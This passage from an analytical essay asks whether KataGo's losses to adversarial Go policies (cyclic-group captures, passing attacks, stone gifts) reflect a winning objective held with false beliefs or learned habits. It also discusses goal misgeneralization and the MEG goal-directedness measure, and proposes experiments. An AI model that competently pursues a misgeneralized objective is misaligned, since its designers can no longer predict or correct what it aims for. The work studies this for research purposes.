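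Similarly, in some of the games that the adversary lost, it delayed capturing the ring because KataGo's policy head suggested no defence, but KataGo searched and defended. If the policy head tended to ignore the ring, a short search was enough to override that tendency.

KataGo's failures with a billion search visits are compatible with winning as its only objective. If very few of the lines it searches reach the capture, the search mostly averages estimates that contain the same mistake, and a program that chooses its move from that average will still play A.

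The weakness of all this evidence is that programmers designed the search to compare estimated results. KataGo as people run it, with this search, is therefore more than a set of fixed habits, but its network alone might still be just that.

### Changing the board or the stakes

The network's evaluation of a dead ring changes greatly when swapping two stones breaks the ring, so the mistake clearly has to do with the ring. But the published comparisons cover only evaluations and activations, not whether the network's preferred move also changed. The researchers kept the best next moves the same with or without the ring, to disturb the game as little as possible.

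A more revealing edit would leave every stone in place and change only the number of bonus points that White gets for moving second, which KataGo's network receives as input. The position would include a group that the network judges correctly, such as a surrounded group without a ring, and that will die unless its owner spends a move on it. In one version, the bonus would be set so that the group decides the game, and in the other so that its owner wins easily whether or not the group survives. A network that plays to win should defend the group reliably in the first version and less reliably in the second, whereas a habit triggered by the look of the group would produce the same move in both.

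If the network passed this test with ordinary groups, it would more likely be neglecting rings because of a bad estimate than because it is insensitive to the result. No published study appears to have run the test.

The altered positions that Lan and colleagues used in 2022 provide some evidence for habits. Wang and colleagues report that adding two carefully chosen moves made KataGo play badly with fewer than 50 search visits, but hardly changed its estimate of its chances of winning at 800 visits. If a program's move gets worse but its more careful estimate stays the same, the move was probably a response to surface features. But the test positions were unrealistic, because the move history implied that KataGo had just played a poor move.

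### Whether the two heads agree

Without search, KataGo chooses moves using only its policy head. It doesn't use the value head's estimates, so it never compares a 99 per cent chance of winning with a 97 per cent chance.

The comparison might still shape the policy head indirectly, because the policy head learns to copy a search that chose its moves largely for their high estimates. If what it learns carries over to rings, the policy head should favour moves that lead to the positions the value head rates highest, even when the value head is wrong.

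Anyone with a copy of KataGo could check this by using the value head to rate the board after each legal move in a ring position, then comparing that ranking with the policy head's. The same positions with the ring broken would provide a baseline. This comparison also seems to be missing from the published work. David Wu found that the outputs of three other programs were badly wrong on ring positions, but two heads can both be wrong without agreeing on a move. They can also disagree outright, as in Zhou and Riis's small Nim program, whose policy head strongly favoured a losing move that its value head rated as bad.

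Agreement between KataGo's policy and value heads would not prove that they serve one objective of winning, because the heads share most of one network. An error in the shared layers would affect both, even if the policy head had learned nothing about comparing results. A stronger test would alter the activations that seem to carry the ring error and check whether the value head's estimate and the policy head's preferred move change together.

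### Play after the danger is obvious

KataGo's estimate often collapses too late for KataGo to save the ring. In the game that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, KataGo never recovered, but they think a human could not have recovered either, so the failure is little evidence of what KataGo was trying to do.

The five winning positions that the adversary failed to convert against KataGo at a million visits are more informative. KataGo broke out and won, as a program playing to win would. But the escapes don't prove that it had detected the danger, since the same moves may just have been good ways to finish the game.

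Shin Jin-seo remarked that KataGo takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. This is consistent with trying to win, given how KataGo's search models the opponent. A person who is losing may set a trap that a strong opponent would see through, hoping that this opponent won't. KataGo's search normally assumes that the opponent will reply as well as KataGo would, so it rates such a trap poorly, and we shouldn't expect KataGo to try it.

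A proper test would use many positions where KataGo is behind but can still win. It would measure how often KataGo picks the move most likely to win, and whether it plays differently in similar positions where it is ahead. Published studies describe individual games but don't seem to make this comparison.

### Passing into a loss and giving away stones

The passing attack doesn't involve rings, so a false belief about rings can't explain it, but a different false belief might. KataGo's network may have wrongly treated the adversary's scattered stones as if they would not count. It predicted a huge win just before it lost, and if that prediction had been right, passing would have been a good way to end the game. On the habits account, the network had instead learned to pass when nothing seemed left to play for, which is nearly always sensible.

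A small amount of search was enough to stop the attack, which again favours the false-belief account for the program as a whole. For the network alone, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, because in both a finished-looking board led to a pass.

Giving away two stones is harder to explain. KataGo may have falsely believed that it could recapture, which the rule against repeating a position forbids. Wu's finding that the version of the rule made no difference to the network's raw outputs supports this. The false belief would explain why giving away the stones seemed harmless, but not why KataGo did it, since it would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

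KataGo may have chosen the gift arbitrarily. When a program is far ahead, dozens of moves may have almost the same estimated chance of winning, and the aim of winning doesn't favour any of them. If the gift and a quiet connecting move both have an estimate of 98 per cent, a program that maximises its estimate could play either.

The aim of winning is then compatible with the gift but doesn't predict it, and a habit can explain it better. If Wu is right that the network has overgeneralised from harmless cases, it may have learned to play that way whenever the shape appears. A small search doesn't always correct the mistake. Most plausibly, then, the policy head favours the gift out of habit, and a false estimate keeps a small search from rejecting it.

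### When extra false beliefs empty the claim

We have now credited KataGo with three false beliefs: that a ring is safe, that scattered stones won't count, and that it can recapture. If we could add another false belief to explain every bad move, the claim that a program plays to win would be empty, because no behaviour could count against it. We could even say that a program moving at random plays to win, as long as we said it believed each move was the best available.

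An added belief should therefore have support beyond the move it is meant to explain, and ideally it should predict something new. The belief about rings meets this standard well. It shows up in the value head's estimate and disappears when someone breaks the ring, and an amateur could use it to plan wins in new games. The belief about scattered stones shows up in the predicted score, and Wu's comparison of the rules supports the belief about recapturing. No similar evidence supports a belief that the gift would actively help KataGo, so adding that belief would only redescribe the move.

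The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a more general reason to limit how much error we attribute to someone. He argued that we can identify what a belief is about only against a background of mostly true beliefs. He asked whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat were thinking about the earth at all, if they shared almost none of our other beliefs about it.

Davidson was writing about people, and he doubted that creatures without language have beliefs, so he would probably have objected to applying this constraint to a Go program. But it is useful even if "belief" means only an estimate that guides moves. We can describe KataGo as judging that a ring is safe because, in nearly every ordinary game, its estimates do depend on which groups are safe. If those estimates were wrong about most groups, we would have no reason to call the error a mistake about safety. KataGo's known errors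 are narrow enough that we can still describe them that way.

Daniel Dennett's test for ascribing beliefs and goals is more permissive. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes it as allowing us to ascribe them when doing so helps us predict what a system will do. Dennett gives the example of a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program contained no explicit rule to do this, but the description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board.

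By this test, it makes sense to say that KataGo plays to win and treats rings as safe. Someone who assumes this can predict that it will leave a ring undefended, play for points elsewhere, and change its move if its search reaches the capture. A list of habits could describe the same behaviour, but it would need a separate entry for the effect of search and a vast number of entries for the rest of KataGo's play.

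### Failing at a goal or pursuing the wrong one

Some failures do suggest that a system has a different aim from the one its designers intended. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes two ways a trained system can fail in unfamiliar situations. It may lose its competence, or it may remain competent but pursue the wrong objective.

Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present what they call the first explicit experimental demonstrations of competent agents pursuing the wrong objective. For instance, an agent that always finds a coin at the far end of a level during training may learn to head for the end. If someone then moves the coin, the agent runs past it while still avoiding obstacles.

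By contrast, when KataGo loses a ring, it loses the game along with many stones and points. That is bad for almost any other goal we might suspect it of having, such as keeping its stones or holding territory. The gift doesn't serve an obvious alternative goal either.

Passing is the exception, because it fits two explanations. KataGo had won those games by the conventions people use with each other, so its network may have been competently pursuing a win under human scoring, which would be the wrong objective for a game under computer rules. Or it may have been pursuing the right objective with a false belief about the score. With search, the program behaved differently because it used the real result whenever it examined a finished game.

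William_S, a commenter on Mikulik's post, proposes a way to measure how much competence a system keeps in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers would infer which reward the system seems to be pursuing there, then train a new system until it earned as much of that reward, and count the training steps. The agent that runs past the coin would score highly, because learning to cross a level full of obstacles takes a lot of training.

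Suppose we inferred from KataGo's losing moves a reward like "let large rings die". A new network could presumably learn to do that very quickly, which would suggest that KataGo had broken down rather than skilfully pursued another goal. But inferring the reward is unreliable, because the same moves fit many combinations of goal and belief.

### Where the objective lies

KataGo's most explicit objective is in its search procedure, which gives some weight to the score as well as to winning, according to the settings that Tseng and colleagues list. In their training runs, a loss normally has a value of −1, but a loss in which the opponent controls the whole board has a value of −1.35. The predicted score therefore has some influence on KataGo's moves, although Wang and colleagues describe the network's extra outputs as only a training aid.

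A mixture of winning and points is still one objective, since the search uses the same scale for every choice. The mixture may help explain why KataGo neglects its rings. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, the invented estimates of 99 and 97 per cent become 0.98 and 0.94, a difference of only 0.04. When a program rates nearly every move as a win, most of what it can still gain is points, and defending a group that seems safe doesn't earn any.

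The value head predicts results and has no objective of its own in this sense. A programmer could make the search use the same predictions to play for a loss just by reversing the sign of the estimates.

This suggests an experiment on the policy head. The reversed search would still use the policy head's suggestions, which favour good moves, so KataGo would probably still play fairly well with few visits. With enough visits, the reversed estimates should outweigh those suggestions, and KataGo should start losing on purpose. The number of visits needed would roughly measure how strongly the policy head favours winning moves by itself, but it wouldn't show whether the policy head does so through habits or through something closer to comparing results.

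Training that rewards winning doesn't have to produce a network that represents winning as a goal, since habits that won games would also survive. An episode from the gift adversary's training shows how hard it is to tell the difference. At one stage, the adversary was dragging many games out to the move limit with long ko fights, and Tseng and colleagues worried that it might be winning unfinished games that it would have lost if play had continued. They began to count games that reached the limit as losses, and the share of such games fell from 59 to 22 per cent. It fell to zero when they made such a game worth less than even the heaviest normal loss. The adversary's behaviour followed its reward, but only after further training, so it might have adjusted its moves to serve a single aim or simply learned new habits.

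The simulated athletes do not search, so when the runner in You Shall Not Pass fell over near an opponent on the ground, it had not compared falling with running and chosen to fall because of a bad estimate. Habits that suited upright opponents explain its behavior much better than a false belief does. Falling over would not have helped even if the runner had mistaken the opponent's posture for a threat, and the runner ran normally once researchers hid the opponent's position from it.

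Dennett's test complicates the contrast because it doesn't require an agent to search. In ordinary matches, we can predict much of what the athletes do by assuming that they are trying to win. Against the adversary, that assumption no longer predicts their behavior, and attributing any single false belief to them doesn't correct the predictions.

KataGo with search is different because its losses with rings are compatible with a single objective, and its response to extra visits is good evidence that it was pursuing one. The evidence about its policy head is much less clear, and the gift attack suggests that some of its moves come from habit.

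### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

For a single decision, $U$ is the utility function (a score for each outcome) that represents the goal. The model assumes that the system chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

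$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the expected utility of that option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the model chooses the best option more reliably. This lets the measure recognise a goal in a system that pursues it imperfectly. If there are $n$ options, MEG is

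$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\right] - \log \frac{1}{n}$$

with the average taken over the system's actual choices.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting model has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. Its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect.

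The same calculation works for invented Go positions in which one of two moves wins and the other loses.

| How often the program plays the winning move | MEG for winning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A program that always finds the losing move is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that always finds the winning move, so the bottom row makes sense even though it looks odd. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

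If researchers tested KataGo only in positions where it misjudges a ring, it would seem to be playing to lose. In a sample of ordinary games, it would score close to the maximum because dangerous rings are rare. Neither result would show whether a false belief caused the mistakes. MEG allows for incompetence but treats it as randomness, and KataGo's errors with rings are systematic.

A modified test could allow for false beliefs by using KataGo's own estimates in place of the true results:

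1. Collect ordinary positions and ring positions, and record the policy head's probabilities for the legal moves in each.
2. Have the value head rate the board after every move.
3. Using only the ordinary positions, find the $\beta$ that best predicts the policy head from those ratings.
4. Using the same ordinary positions, fit a rival model that predicts moves from local shapes and liberty counts, without any estimate of who will win.
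5. Compare how well the two models predict the policy head in the ring positions.

If the model based on estimates predicted moves better than its rival, that would favour one aim with a false belief, and the opposite result would favour habits. Researchers would have to fix both models before they looked at the ring positions, because a flexible enough utility function or a long enough list of habits could fit any set of moves.

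The test should also include positions from the gift attack. If many moves there have nearly the same estimate, the model based on estimates can't predict which one the network will choose, but a model of habits might predict the gift.
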